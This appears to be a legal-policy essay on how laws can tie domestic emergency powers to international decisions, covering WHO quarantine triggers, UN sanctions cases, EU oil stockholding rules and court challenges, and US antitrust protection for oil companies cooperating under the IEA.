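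The six disagreed about the major questions doctrine. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on it and rejected any exception for emergency statutes. They also rejected one for foreign affairs, at least for tariffs, which the constitution assigns to Congress alone. Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and Kavanaugh's dissent supported an exception for foreign affairs. Therefore, no majority has decided whether the doctrine applies to emergency powers over foreign affairs.

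Clear drafting would satisfy all three groups. Roberts contrasted IEEPA with statutes in which Congress did delegate tariff powers. Those statutes used words such as "duty". Many set limits, in one case 15 per cent for 150 days, and others required investigations or hearings first. A law that lets the president "take all necessary measures" to meet an international commitment is weak by this standard. The drafter should list the orders that the president may give, set their maximum length and say which companies they reach. A president who claims a new power under an old statute that nobody has used that way should also expect the argument that succeeded here.

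### The challenge to the WHO definition

The objection came closest to a direct test in public health. In January 2017 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule with five definitions of a "public health emergency", which help determine when federal officials may quarantine people. Two depended on a decision by a US official. The other three covered diseases that had been notified to WHO, that its Director-General had determined to be an emergency, or for which the Director-General had issued recommendations.

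In the Oklahoma Attorney General's *Petition for Rulemaking*, the attorneys general of 15 states asked HHS in July 2022 to remove the references to WHO from the rule, which they said let WHO invoke emergency powers in the United States. HHS refused, saying that it would continue to make its own decisions and that the references told the public what the department might consider. Texas and Oklahoma then sued, and the Texas Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* repeated the claim that the rule unlawfully delegated power.

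*State of Texas v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2023) ended in August 2023, when Judge Terry Means of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas dismissed it because the states could not show a concrete injury. He accepted that WHO alone could bring about a "public health emergency" as the rule defined it. But such an emergency did not itself put anyone in quarantine, because other laws left that choice to US officials. The government had also never relied solely on the WHO definitions, and the states offered no evidence that it would.

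Means expressly did not decide whether the definitions were proper, and he left the states free to sue again. Their best opportunity would come after a quarantine order that did rest on a WHO declaration, when the government would have to defend its trigger in court during the outbreak. HHS could have avoided much of this risk by making the rule's text match its explanation. The department described WHO's view as something it might consider, but under the text that view was enough to create the emergency. That change would not have slowed any quarantine order.

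Some US states have passed laws against WHO authority. A 2024 Louisiana law denies WHO any jurisdiction or power in the state and forbids state agencies to enforce its rules. A 2023 Florida law bars public bodies from enforcing an international health organisation's policies unless state law, a state rule or an executive order authorises it.

These laws cannot limit federal powers, because valid federal law overrides state law, and WHO already had no power to give orders in Louisiana. They do affect cooperation, because the federal government relies heavily on state health departments in an outbreak and cannot compel state officials to run a federal programme. If a president wanted to follow a WHO recommendation in a state whose law forbade its officials to help, federal staff would have to do the work.

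### How strong is the objection?

Defenders of international triggers reply that Congress makes the law and the foreign decision is only a fact on which the law depends. Good precedent supports this view. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892) the Supreme Court upheld a statute that told the president to suspend duty-free treatment of imports from countries whose tariffs on American goods he found unfair. Federal appeals courts have also upheld the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal offence to trade in wildlife taken in breach of foreign law.

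The reply works well when a foreign body decides only whether an emergency exists. It is less convincing if the body also decides how many barrels each company must ship, because the foreign decision then determines what the order requires.

Defenders also point out that the United States takes part in the decision. An elected president can block any IEA decision that creates a new duty. The treaty's original emergency procedure offers less protection, because the United States cannot stop the measures alone. A PHEIC offers less still, since member states do not vote on it.

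Finally, Congress can take the power back by repealing the trigger, whatever the treaty requires, because in US courts a later statute prevails over an earlier treaty. But the president could veto the repeal, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him. Roberts made a similar point about tariffs in *Learning Resources*.

The objection is therefore weak against a law that leaves the order to a US official, and fairly strong against one that lets an international body write the order. I don't expect courts to strike down the first kind of law, although no Supreme Court decision settles the matter.

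### UN sanctions in European courts

European courts have reviewed laws that came closer to giving international decisions automatic effect. The UN Security Council can require every member state to freeze the assets of people it links to terrorism, and governments have copied its lists directly into their own law. The courts were more concerned with how the people on the lists could challenge the decision than with who had made it.

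Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, appeared on the UN list in October 2001, and the EU froze his assets under a regulation that copied the list. He had not seen the evidence against him. A lower EU court largely declined to review the regulation, because that would have meant indirectly reviewing the Security Council's decision. In *Kadi* (3 September 2008), the EU Court of Justice reversed that ruling. It said it was reviewing an EU regulation, and that every EU measure must respect fundamental rights even when it carries out a UN duty.

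The EU had given Kadi no reasons and no effective way to defend himself, so the court annulled the regulation as it applied to him. The court accepted that the authorities did not have to warn him before the freeze, since he could have moved his money, as long as they gave reasons promptly afterwards. It also left the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure. The EU listed him again within that time, and the litigation continued until he won a final judgment in 2013.

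In *Ahmed v HM Treasury*, decided on 27 January 2010, the UK Supreme Court considered orders made under the United Nations Act 1946. The Act let the government make, without a vote in Parliament, any orders "necessary or expedient" to carry out certain Security Council decisions. One order let the Treasury freeze the assets of people it reasonably suspected of involvement in terrorism. Another automatically froze the assets of everyone on the UN's al-Qaeda list.

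The court struck down the first order and the relevant part of the second. It held that general words in an old statute could not authorise ministers to override basic rights, and that Parliament would have to give that authority expressly. The first order covered people who were merely under suspicion, which the Security Council resolution did not require. The second gave people on the list no effective way to challenge their listing in court.

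On 10 February, two weeks after the judgment, Parliament passed a temporary act that restored the terrorism freezes until the end of the year. Under the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, UN listings again take effect automatically in sanctions regimes that carry out UN duties, but listed people can ask the government to seek their removal and can challenge a refusal in court. Automatic effect is therefore possible in the United Kingdom if Parliament chooses it in clear words and provides a remedy. Congress could not cure a nondelegation problem in the same way by passing an act, because the US constitution limits Congress itself.

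A company named individually in an emergency order is in a similar position to a person on a sanctions list. An order to every refiner above a certain size raises fewer such problems. If a law allows orders against named companies, it should require reasons and offer a prompt hearing after the order takes effect.

### Four ways to write the trigger

The table shows how four designs would work in the flood act and how each would probably fare if the country had the US constitution.

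| Design | How the flood act would work | Earliest order | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic effect | Dam operators must store water once the commission declares an emergency | Immediate | A court strikes it down as a delegation |
| Condition for a finding | After a declaration, the minister may order storage if she finds that the flood threatens towns | Same day | The minister refuses |
| One factor among several | The minister may order storage if a flood threatens towns, and must consider any declaration | Same day | Vague standards, and little assurance for the neighbours |
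| Fast vote | The minister proposes an order and both houses vote on it | Days to weeks | Legislators reject it |

**Automatic effect** gives other governments the most certainty. In the United States it is best suited to small duties whose content Congress has already fixed. For example, a declaration could automatically require companies to report their stocks each day, while an order to ship oil would still need the president's finding. If Congress wants to go further, it can add a fallback in case a court strikes down the automatic rule, as it did in a 1985 budget law. The Supreme Court invalidated that law's main mechanism the next year, and the fallback took its place.

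**A condition for a finding** is the best general choice because it keeps the decision with an accountable official, who can act within hours. But both the foreign body and the official have to act, so either can block the order. Section 161(d) avoids dependence on the foreign body by allowing a domestic emergency as an alternative ground. Congress could reduce the risk of the president blocking the order by requiring a decision within a fixed time, say 48 hours, and published reasons for any refusal. The president could still refuse.

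**Treating the international body's decision as one factor** makes a delegation challenge even less likely to succeed if the law states a clear standard. It also lets the official act when the body is slow or divided, but it gives other governments little idea of what the country will do. Courts can review a cabinet secretary's order under the Administrative Procedure Act, and companies could argue that the secretary gave the body's decision too much or too little weight. But the Supreme Court held in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992) that the act does not cover the president.

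**A fast vote** largely removes the objection, because elected legislators approve the order themselves. In the United States, both houses must pass the measure and the president must sign it, or Congress must override his veto. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that one house cannot act alone with legal effect. This process takes time even under great pressure. In 2008 the Treasury sent Congress its bank rescue plan on 20 September. The House rejected a version on 29 September, and the rescue became law on 3 October, 13 days after the Treasury sent its plan. A debate of the same length over oil would leave only two of the 15 days that the IEP Agreement allows.

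Legislators can also vote after the order takes effect. The president makes a finding and issues the order, which lapses unless the legislature approves it by a set date. In the UK, emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them. The US tariff power with the 150-day limit is similar, since only an act of Congress can extend it. For an emergency order to industry, 30 days seems reasonable. That is more than twice as long as the bank rescue took, and companies would know within a month whether their elected representatives supported the order.

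## Reaching oil in private hands under EU stockholding laws

The US government owned every barrel it promised in March 2026, but most other governments depended at least partly on companies. The IEA's breakdown of the release lists 280 million barrels from public stocks, but 172 million of those were American. The other members planned to supply about 108 million barrels from public stocks and 119 million from obligated industry stocks. (A further 28 million would come from extra production, and the IEA said the split could still change.)

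A well-drafted trigger does not help a government if companies have already sold the oil. The law has to make them store it in ordinary times, when storage costs money and the oil isn't needed, and then let them sell it in an emergency. *Council Directive 2009/119/EC* (Council of the European Union, 2009) sets out the EU's rules on this. An EU directive obliges member states to achieve a result but leaves each to pass its own law, so an oil company's obligations come from national law.

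### What the directive requires

Each member state must ensure that the oil stocks held for its benefit always equal at least 90 days of its average net imports or 61 days of its average consumption, whichever is greater. The 90-day figure is normally larger for a country with no oil wells, so the consumption test matters for countries that produce oil. If a country uses 100,000 barrels a day and imports half of them, 90 days of imports come to 4.5 million barrels and 61 days of consumption to 6.1 million, so it must hold 6.1 million. The IEA treaty's requirement is based only on imports and would be 4.5 million.

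When calculating their stocks, states must leave out oil in pipelines, service stations and tankers at sea, as well as military stocks, and then deduct 10 per cent from the rest. A state therefore needs about 100 days' worth of eligible oil to report 90.

The European Commission revised the calculation rules in 2018. States use figures from the year before last until the previous year's statistics are ready. One change moved the switch to the newer figures from the end of March to the end of June, according to the Council of the European Union's consolidated text. In August 2026 the EU's legal database still listed the directive's 1 January 2020 version as current, so the record oil release had not yet led to any change in it.

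The directive lets each state decide who holds the oil. A state can buy stocks itself, require companies to hold them, or set up a central stockholding entity. It may have only one such entity, which must be non-profit and exists mainly to acquire, keep and sell emergency oil. The entity can charge companies for taking over their duty, but it may not charge more than the service costs or demand payment before the stocks exist.

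Under the directive, a company with a stockholding duty has the right to delegate at least part of it to its own country's central entity, a willing central entity in another country, or another company with spare oil or tanks. If the oil will be in another country, both governments must approve in advance. A state can restrict delegation, but since the end of 2017 every company must be able to delegate at least 30 per cent of its duty. A state can also require companies to delegate to its own central entity.

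The right to delegate mainly helps small importers. A refiner needs large tanks and a lot of oil to run its plant, and it can count some of that oil towards its stockholding duty. A trader who buys diesel by the shipload and resells it may have almost no stock. Without delegation, the trader would have to build or rent tanks, perhaps from a competitor.

A state is still responsible for its stocks when it delegates holding them. If a company in the Netherlands holds oil for Belgium and an inspector finds the tanks half empty, Belgium has broken its obligation and must make up the shortfall.

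### How an IEA decision frees the stocks

For emergencies, Article 20 requires every member state to have procedures for releasing stocks quickly and for restricting consumption, for instance by giving some users priority.

A member state that lets its emergency stocks fall below the minimum is normally breaking EU law. But if the IEA's Governing Board has decided on a release, the state may use those stocks to meet its obligations under the decision. It must notify the Commission immediately, but it does not need permission.

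The directive defines the trigger broadly, as "any decision in force" by the Governing Board to make oil available through stock releases or additional measures. This largely avoids the question that arises under EPCA of whether a collective action obliges a country to sell. Article 20 does contain the phrase "international obligations under that decision", but this is unlikely to cause problems in practice. The directive's preamble says that states should carry out IEA decisions, and the Commission has other ways to approve a release.

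Under Article 20, a state "may" use its stocks, which removes an obstacle in EU law but does not order anyone to sell. The Commission can recommend that other member states also release oil, but it cannot require them to. This matters most for EU countries outside the IEA, such as Bulgaria, which have no vote on its Governing Board.

If the IEA has not acted, a state in difficulty can ask for a meeting of the Coordination Group, a consultative body of national representatives. The Commission must arrange the meeting within four days. It then decides whether a major supply disruption has occurred and, if so, authorises the release of the quantities the affected states have proposed.

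In a local or very urgent crisis, a state can immediately release what it needs and inform the Commission afterwards. According to the preamble, a change in oil prices does not count as such a crisis, but a cut in gas supplies can if power stations have to burn oil instead. After any of these releases, the Commission sets a reasonable deadline for refilling the stocks.

### Companies that went to court

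Companies have challenged the duty to hold oil several times. A 1965 West German law required importers to keep 45 days' supply and refiners 65. Importers with no links to a refining company complained that the law hit them much harder than their larger competitors. Germany's Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 1971) decided four of these complaints together on 16 March 1971.

The court regarded the law as enlisting private firms for a public task, and tested it against the constitutional guarantees of occupational freedom, equality and property. It held that the state may enlist firms if the burden is proportionate, but that the lack of a hardship rule for the independent importers was unconstitutional.

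In August 1973 the government sent parliament a bill to close this gap, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes über Mindestvorräte an Erdölerzeugnissen* (1973). It also raised the stockholding duty to 70 days for importers and 90 for refiners. A Bundestag committee gave as its reason that oil's share of the country's primary energy had grown from 36 per cent in 1964 to 55 per cent, and that 95 per cent of the oil came from abroad.

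A hardship rule could help the weakest importers, but refiners and traders still competed under unequal burdens. A new bill, the *Entwurf eines Gesetzes über die Bevorratung mit Erdöl und Erdölerzeugnissen* (1978), proposed a public corporation to hold stocks for the whole industry. This became the Erdölbevorratungsverband (EBV), which still holds Germany's emergency oil. It was created partly because of the unfairness that importers had challenged in court.

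Austria's Constitutional Court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof (1989), also accepted that a duty to hold stocks served the public interest, but it struck down rules that made companies contract with a storage operator backed by a state guarantee. The court delayed the effect of its ruling until after 15 December 1990, which gave the legislature about a year to write new rules while the old ones stayed in force. In a later case brought by an oil importer, the court held that keeping the reserves inside Austria sufficiently served the public interest, citing the country's location and the structure of its supply.

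Bulgaria went much further than Germany or Austria. Its law places the duty on importers of a wide range of energy products, in proportion to their share of national imports, and the state decides which fuel they must hold. The Varna Administrative Court (2022) described the case of Solvay Sodi, which imported 295,844 tonnes of petroleum coke in 2021 to fire its own power plant. In April 2022 the state reserve agency ordered the company to hold 53,422 tonnes of heavy fuel oil for a year at its own expense, although it neither used nor traded in that fuel.

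The company argued that the amount was comparable to Bulgaria's total consumption of the fuel in 2021. Its own tanks were far too small, and it said it could not find enough storage to rent. The agency replied that storage firms had reported 65,156 tonnes of free space, and that the company could ask to replace some of the fuel oil with petrol or diesel. It could also delegate up to half of its duty to holders in other EU countries. An expert witness confirmed that the agency had applied the formula correctly. In November 2022 the agency fined the company 26.7 million leva (about €13.7 million), or 500 leva for each tonne it should have held.

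The Varna court asked the EU Court of Justice whether the directive allowed this. It had already sent similar questions in cases brought by Trade Express-L, a trading company, and Devnia Tsiment, a cement maker. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2024) answered those questions on 30 April 2024 in its *Trade Express-L* judgment.

The court ruled largely in favour of the state. A country can meet its duty by holding only some types of fuel, and it can impose the duty on companies that import any of the listed products. A company may have to hold a fuel unrelated to its business, at considerable cost, as long as the duty is proportionate. The court left national judges to decide whether a particular order is proportionate. Solvay Sodi could therefore still argue that its order was not, although its storage year had ended ten months before the judgment.

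None of these courts denied that the state can make private companies store emergency oil. The companies had the most success when they challenged how a law distributed the burden. A legislature can avoid many such cases by including a hardship rule and giving every company a realistic way to pay someone else to hold the oil. Bulgaria's scheme looks weakest on delegation, because a right to delegate is of little use if the country lacks spare tanks.

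### Agencies, companies and mixed systems

European countries have chosen different mixtures of public and private holding. The table compares six EU countries with the United Kingdom, which left the EU in 2020. The last column gives the IEA's figures for March 2026.

| Country | Main holders | Legal step that releases the oil | Contribution in March 2026 (million barrels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | EBV, a public corporation | Ordinance by the economy ministry | 19.5 from public stocks |
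| Ireland | National Oil Reserves Agency (NORA) | Direction from the minister | 1.7 from public stocks |
| France | Companies and a joint industry system | Decision by the energy minister | 14.6, breakdown not yet available |
| Italy | Companies, with a central entity | Ministerial decree | 10.0 from industry stocks |
| Spain | Companies and CORES, a central entity | Decision by the Council of Ministers | 11.6 from industry stocks |
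| Sweden | Companies | Government decision to lower the duty | 2.1 from industry stocks |
| United Kingdom | Companies | Change to the minister's directions | 14.0 from industry stocks |

In Germany and Ireland, the government gives its instructions to a body created to carry them out. The German ministry can issue its ordinance without the consent of the upper house of parliament. The EBV, Germany's stockholding body, then sells oil it already owns, so refiners and traders do not have to give up any of theirs.

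In France, companies that put fuel on the market are responsible for a stock in proportion to their sales. They keep part of it themselves and pay an industry committee to cover the rest, mostly with oil owned by SAGESS, a separate stockholding company. This gives the minister a large common stock and a smaller one spread among the companies' depots, so two kinds of holder have to act on the same decision.

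Sweden relies on companies to hold stocks, and its Energy Agency sets how much each must hold. Italy and Spain both have a central entity that owns oil, yet the IEA listed their entire contributions as industry stocks. A government with such an entity can still meet an international commitment by reducing the stocks that companies must hold and keeping the entity's oil for later.

Lowering a company's stockholding duty allows it to sell oil but does not require it to. Suppose a Swedish company must hold 50,000 tonnes and has 55,000. The government lowers its duty to 45,000 and reports 5,000 tonnes to the IEA. The company may now sell 10,000 tonnes, but if it expects prices to rise it may keep all 55,000, and the market receives nothing extra. High prices usually encourage companies to sell, so the method often works. But a government that wants certainty needs a separate power to order sales.

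In Britain, section 6 of the Energy Act 1976 lets the minister direct companies to hold stocks and reduce the amount they must hold. If a special Order in Council (a formal order of the monarch on ministers' advice) is in force, section 2 also lets the minister direct how companies produce, supply and use fuel. The government can make that order to meet its obligations under the IEP Agreement, or because of an actual or threatened emergency at home. A minister could therefore first lower the stock duty and, if companies held on to their oil, use section 2 to direct them to supply it.

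The figures for March 2026 do not show that either design can supply more oil than the other. EU members in the IEA's table promised 91.7 million barrels. Countries that reported only public stocks promised 33.4 million, countries that reported only industry stocks promised 33.9 million, and countries for which the IEA had no breakdown, including France and the Netherlands, promised 24.4 million. These were planned contributions, so they cannot show how much companies actually sold from industry stocks.

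The directive encourages states to store fuel that people can use immediately, whoever holds it. States can choose to hold "specific stocks", a reserve of refined products that the state or its central entity must own. If a state does not commit to at least 30 days of specific stocks for a full year, at least one-third of its total obligation must be refined products. The European contributions in March 2026 were mainly refined products, while the United States supplied only crude oil.

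### What the stocks cost a driver

Who pays for emergency oil stocks depends on who holds them. If an agency holds them, oil companies pay a levy or membership contribution on the fuel they sell and usually pass it on to their customers. If companies must hold the stocks themselves, each pays for its own tanks and borrowing, and the cost is included in the price of fuel without being shown separately. If the state buys the oil from its ordinary budget, taxpayers pay, including those who do not drive.

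An invented example gives an idea of the size of a levy. A country uses 10 billion litres of fuel a year, and its agency holds 90 days' worth:

- The stock is 10 billion × 90/365, or about 2.47 billion litres.
- The agency bought it at €0.50 a litre, for about €1.23 billion, and borrowed the money at 4 per cent. Interest costs about €49 million a year.
- Renting tanks and replacing ageing fuel costs 2.5 cents a litre, or about €62 million a year.
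- The total is about €111 million, which the agency spreads over 10 billion litres.

The levy comes to 1.1 cents a litre, so a driver who fills a 50-litre tank pays about 55 cents for the country's emergency stock. If the agency had paid €0.80 a litre for the oil, the levy would be 1.4 cents. Ireland's agency charged 2 cents a litre for many years.

A levy per litre treats a refiner and a small importer alike, because each pays according to what it sells. It also gives the agency a steady income that does not depend on annual funding votes in parliament. But a visible levy is easy to attack when fuel is expensive, and if a government suspends it for long, the agency must rely on savings or borrowing.

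### What happens when a holder goes bankrupt

If an oil company fails, its creditors have no claim on oil owned by an agency. The agency may still have trouble if its oil is mixed with commercial oil in the failed company's tanks. For this reason the directive requires states to keep a detailed register of where their emergency stocks are. Specific stocks have stronger protection. Nobody may move them out of a shared tank without written permission from the owner and the authorities of the country where they are held. That country must also make them completely immune from seizure, even if they belong to another member state.

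Oil that a company owns has no such immunity under the directive. If the company goes bankrupt, the oil becomes part of its estate, and its creditors will want it sold for the best price. The directive therefore forbids the state to count that oil. If the company held four of a country's 90 days of stocks, the country has 86 days in its next report and must find the other four elsewhere, although the barrels are still in the same tanks. The rule keeps the statistics accurate but does not give the government control of the oil.

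An oil crisis can bankrupt traders who borrowed heavily or promised to deliver fuel at old prices, so some of these stocks may no longer count as emergency stocks just when the government needs them. States that rely mainly on companies to hold their stocks must explain every year how they would control them in a disruption. A national law could go further by giving the state a right to buy a bankrupt company's emergency oil at the market price before creditors can sell it.

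Contracts known as tickets are also vulnerable. A company with too little oil can pay another company for the right to buy a certain amount in an emergency. That oil counts towards the first company's stockholding duty, although the seller still owns it. If the seller goes bankrupt, the buyer may have only a claim for compensation instead of the oil.

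## Protecting oil companies that act together from antitrust law

Stockholding laws such as Germany's or Sweden's deal with each company or agency separately. If a shortage is severe enough to start the IEA's oil-sharing system, companies must also work together, because they know where the oil is and run most of the ships that carry it. GAO's *U.S. Oil Companies' Involvement In The International Energy Program* (1977) describes the IEA's early plans, which relied on about 30 companies that together handled an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of international trade in "free world" oil.

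### Why sharing oil is legally risky

When sharing begins, each company tells the IEA how much oil it produces, imports and exports in each country. The IEA's staff calculate which countries must give up oil and which should receive it. Companies then offer to divert ships, or to take diverted cargoes, until the figures balance as nearly as possible. In a real emergency, about 20 oil company experts, called the Industry Supply Advisory Group, would work in Paris to help the staff match these offers.

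These experts work for competing companies, and US antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices or divide markets. Rivals who study each other's shipments and decide which country gets which cargo come close to dividing a market. A government's request does not automatically excuse them. Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. A company that diverts a cargo may also breach its contract with the original buyer.

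US oil companies told Congress's auditors that they would not take part voluntarily without protection from antitrust suits, according to GAO's *Unresolved Issues Remain Concerning U.S. Participation in the International Energy Agency* (1981). At first they relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which let the president exempt certain agreements from the antitrust laws. Congress wanted closer supervision and passed section 252 of EPCA in December 1975. The section, now headed *International voluntary agreements* in the U.S. Code, gives companies antitrust protection for carrying out the IEA's emergency measures only if they follow a set procedure.

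### How a company earns the protection

The energy secretary first makes rules, with the attorney general's approval. Both must consult the secretary of state and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department. Under these rules, companies may draw up a voluntary agreement, which sets the general terms of their cooperation, and plans of action, which describe the steps they may take. Each plan must be as specific as circumstances reasonably allow.

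The attorney general must approve each agreement or plan before companies carry it out. The attorney general and the FTC must receive the text 20 days in advance, although the energy secretary can shorten this period in an emergency if the attorney general agrees. The Justice Department and the FTC take part in the drafting from the beginning and can propose alternatives that do less harm to competition. The attorney general can revoke an approval at any time, but companies remain protected for actions they took before the revocation.

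Companies may not meet to develop or carry out an agreement unless a regular full-time federal employee is present. Normally a federal employee must also call and chair the meeting, and the public may attend. Congress dropped those two requirements for IEA bodies, but a US official must still attend. There must be a full record of every meeting, verbatim where practicable, and of every communication between the companies outside meetings.

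The oil companies' agreement dates from 1976, and the Department of Energy's *Voluntary Agreement and Plan of Action to Implement the International Energy Program* (1998) contains its amended text. A company can join only if the energy secretary asks it to, with the attorney general's approval. It must keep its records for five years. Its experts in Paris may not pass confidential information about other companies to their employer, except what the sharing procedure requires. Eleven companies belonged in 1998, including Exxon, Mobil, Chevron and Shell Oil.

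Under one doubtful clause of the agreement, a plan counts as approved during an emergency if neither the energy secretary nor the attorney general objects within 20 days. Under the statute, however, companies may not carry out a plan "unless approved by the Attorney General". A plaintiff could argue that silence is not approval, and a company that had relied on the clause might lose its protection.

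### What the defense covers

Section 252 does not stop anyone from suing an oil company. It gives the company a defense to raise in court, against both civil suits and prosecutions, under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. The company must prove that:

- it acted to develop or carry out a voluntary agreement or plan under the section;
- it complied with the section and the rules made under it;
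- if it was carrying out an agreement or plan, the approved text specified the action or reasonably contemplated it.

The defense fails if the company acted for the purpose of injuring competition, but the other side has to prove that purpose. A harmful effect is not enough. If a company diverts a cargo to meet an approved plan and a small refiner loses business as a result, the defense still applies.

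The second requirement is the riskiest for companies, because one that did what the IEA asked could still lose the defense over a missing record or an unmonitored meeting. Under the voluntary agreement, a failure by the IEA or a US official does not affect the defense, but this does not protect a company from its own mistakes.

A separate defense covers broken contracts. A company sued in federal or state court can argue that the breach resulted mainly from something it did to carry out an approved agreement or plan. The defense applies only to actions during an "international energy supply emergency". As with section 251, the president must first determine that one exists.

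### Getting company data to Paris

Sharing requires company data, but US law limits what the government itself can send to the IEA. Section 254 of EPCA, reproduced in the U.S. Code as *Exchange of information with International Energy Agency*, normally requires officials to combine commercial data so that nobody can identify the company behind it. They may send uncombined data during an international energy supply emergency, or if the president certifies that the IEA keeps such information secure. As of 1981, no president had issued this certification.

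Companies therefore send their figures to the IEA themselves. They first need written permission, known as a clearance, from the Energy Department. To grant one, the department must consult the State Department and get the agreement of the Justice Department, which consults the FTC.

In the early years, officials granted clearances for short periods and only when they saw an actual or approaching oil emergency. They issued one in November 1978, during the Iranian revolution, and extended it repeatedly until 30 June 1980. The IEA then asked for more time because the market was still uncertain. The Energy and State departments wanted to agree, but the Justice Department studied the market, concluded that no emergency was imminent and did not consent, so the clearance lapsed. In September war broke out between Iraq and Iran, and the government issued a new one.

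In 1981 the GAO complained that officials had not put the decision or their reasons in writing, and asked whether an antitrust agency should be able to overrule the Energy and State departments on conditions in the oil market. It did not say whether the Justice Department had been right. The department replied that it had received only an informal request, with no evidence of an emergency.

The IEA's more basic objection was that it needed continuous data to see shortages coming. A law that lets companies share data only when an emergency is near makes it harder for officials to detect one approaching. Drafters could avoid this by allowing routine reporting to the international body at all times and applying the stricter conditions only to exchanges between competitors.

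### What the auditors found

The IEA tested its sharing system in Paris from 4 October to 18 November 1976. Thirty-one companies took part, 20 of them American. Nine experts from seven companies played the part of the advisory group, using supply figures that were nearly 18 months old and that the companies had altered for the test.

The GAO counted 236 formal meetings of the group, some only a minute long, and at least one US official attended each. The experts also recorded 1,191 telephone calls and conversations that no official had monitored, and marked about 171 of them as possibly involving confidential information. US monitors thought the experts had behaved well, but could not know how many other conversations had gone unrecorded.

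The records of more than a third of the formal meetings did not show that anyone from the Justice Department or the FTC attended. Section 252 makes those two agencies responsible for protecting competition, but requires only that some federal employee attend. The GAO asked Congress to clarify the point. The current text still contains both provisions, so an official with no antitrust training can satisfy the attendance rule.

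In the test, participants had to record even routine administrative exchanges. They also thought the record-keeping would be unworkable in a real emergency, and the government's own monitors had doubts. This is a serious weakness in the scheme, because a company that falls behind on its records in a crisis risks losing its defense.

By 1981 the GAO had attended several industry meetings and found no evidence that companies had used them to restrict competition. The large companies led the discussions because they had more staff and money to devote to them. Company lawyers kept their clients to the agenda, so government monitors rarely had to intervene. The Federal Trade Commission's twelfth regular report to Congress, *US oil company participation in the International Energy Program*, likewise found recent discussions to be "of little competitive concern". The commission warned that the next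 test might be the first to deal with prices, and promised to monitor it carefully.

These findings are reassuring about the meetings but offer little evidence about a real shortage, when companies would exchange current figures and decide where actual cargoes went. The monitors of the 1976 test accepted that this could harm competition.

### Extending the defense to stock releases

For more than 20 years the defense covered only the treaty's oil-sharing and information systems. This became a problem after 1984, when the IEA turned to coordinated stock releases. The IEA could not consult US companies while preparing its plan for the Gulf War, because section 252 did not protect them if they gave advice. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Energy Policy and Conservation Act Amendments* (1997) proposed to protect companies that share information before a coordinated action,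 even if the action involves no physical sharing of oil. Congress made the change in 1998.

Section 252 now covers emergency measures the Governing Board has adopted for the coordinated release of stocks "held or controlled by governments" and for complementary actions by governments. It names the Board's 1984 decision as an example. An amended voluntary agreement followed in the same year.

It is less clear whether companies may advise on the stocks that governments require industry to hold. A government that can raise or lower this requirement arguably controls the oil, and lowering the requirement could also count as a complementary action. These are good arguments, but Congress could have avoided the question by mentioning such stocks.

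After the 1998 amendment, companies may advise the IEA together during a stock release, under supervision. The antitrust defense still does not cover joint decisions about allocating oil internationally, unless the treaty's sharing chapters require that allocation during an international energy supply emergency.

The Justice Department, which helped write the new agreement, said its role was to ensure that companies could not use the agreement to collude on prices. The FTC did not object, but noted that the text lacked details of how companies would deal with each other and the IEA. FTC staff expected later amendments to add these details.

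### Deals that companies arrange themselves

Even in a full emergency, antitrust protection depends on how companies arrange a transaction. GAO's *International Energy Agency* (1988) explains that companies in a Type 1 transaction rearrange their supplies as they choose to meet the crisis, while those in a Type 2 transaction deal with the IEA. Officials can follow Type 2 transactions more easily because the IEA takes part in them.

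In 1985 Congress added another requirement for Type 1 transactions under newly approved plans. The energy secretary must send the plan to Congress, and the defenses do not apply to these transactions until 90 days of continuous session have passed. The count excludes any period in which either house adjourns for more than three days, so the wait can be much longer than 90 calendar days. Congress can block the protection by enacting a joint resolution. The wait ends early if either house votes such a resolution down.

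This is too slow for a crisis that has already begun. Unless a house of Congress votes early, the president's first 90-day determination would expire before the protection started. A government that wanted companies to use Type 1 transactions would have to send Congress the plan before a crisis.

An early draft of the Justice and Energy departments' plan protected some Type 1 transactions, but the departments had trouble ensuring that companies would report enough for the antitrust agencies to monitor them. Some countries had blocking statutes, which barred companies from giving foreign authorities information about affiliates there. The final plan protected only Type 2 transactions and required companies to try to get the blocking statutes lifted. It became part of the voluntary agreement in 1988 as the Second Plan of Action, about seven years after the Energy Department published a proposed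 plan for comment.

Foreign governments and companies had long complained about US supervision. One critic asked what good antitrust laws would be "when the West goes down the drain". The GAO found as many as seven US officials at some industry meetings. The only other authority that ever sent a monitor was the European Economic Community (EEC), the EU's predecessor.

The EEC's competition officials required advance notice of meetings and had the right to attend, but accepted copies of the minutes and documents instead. They could object at a meeting or within 30 days, and could penalise a company only for what it did after learning of the objection. In 1983 the European Commission exempted the oil-sharing scheme from the EEC's ban on agreements that restrict competition, and it renewed the exemption in 1994.

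### A cargo swap during a collective action

Suppose a war cuts world oil supplies by 4 per cent, and IEA members agree on a collective action. Two US companies, A and B, belong to the voluntary agreement. B's refinery in Italy will run out of crude oil in a week. A has a tanker with 600,000 barrels in the Atlantic, bound for its refinery in Texas, and B has a cargo of the same size due in Texas three weeks later. The companies agree that A's tanker will go to Italy and that A will take B's later cargo.

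Companies swap cargoes in normal times too, and a single swap is not necessarily illegal. The antitrust risk increases if the two companies also discuss how much oil each country should get, or exchange their delivery schedules. An Italian refiner that had hoped to buy market share from one of them might then sue both.

Oil companies A and B first discuss the shortage at an IEA advisory meeting, where a US official is present and someone keeps a full record. They have clearance for the schedules they show each other. If they discuss how to carry out the stock release, the antitrust defense probably covers that discussion because of the 1998 amendment.

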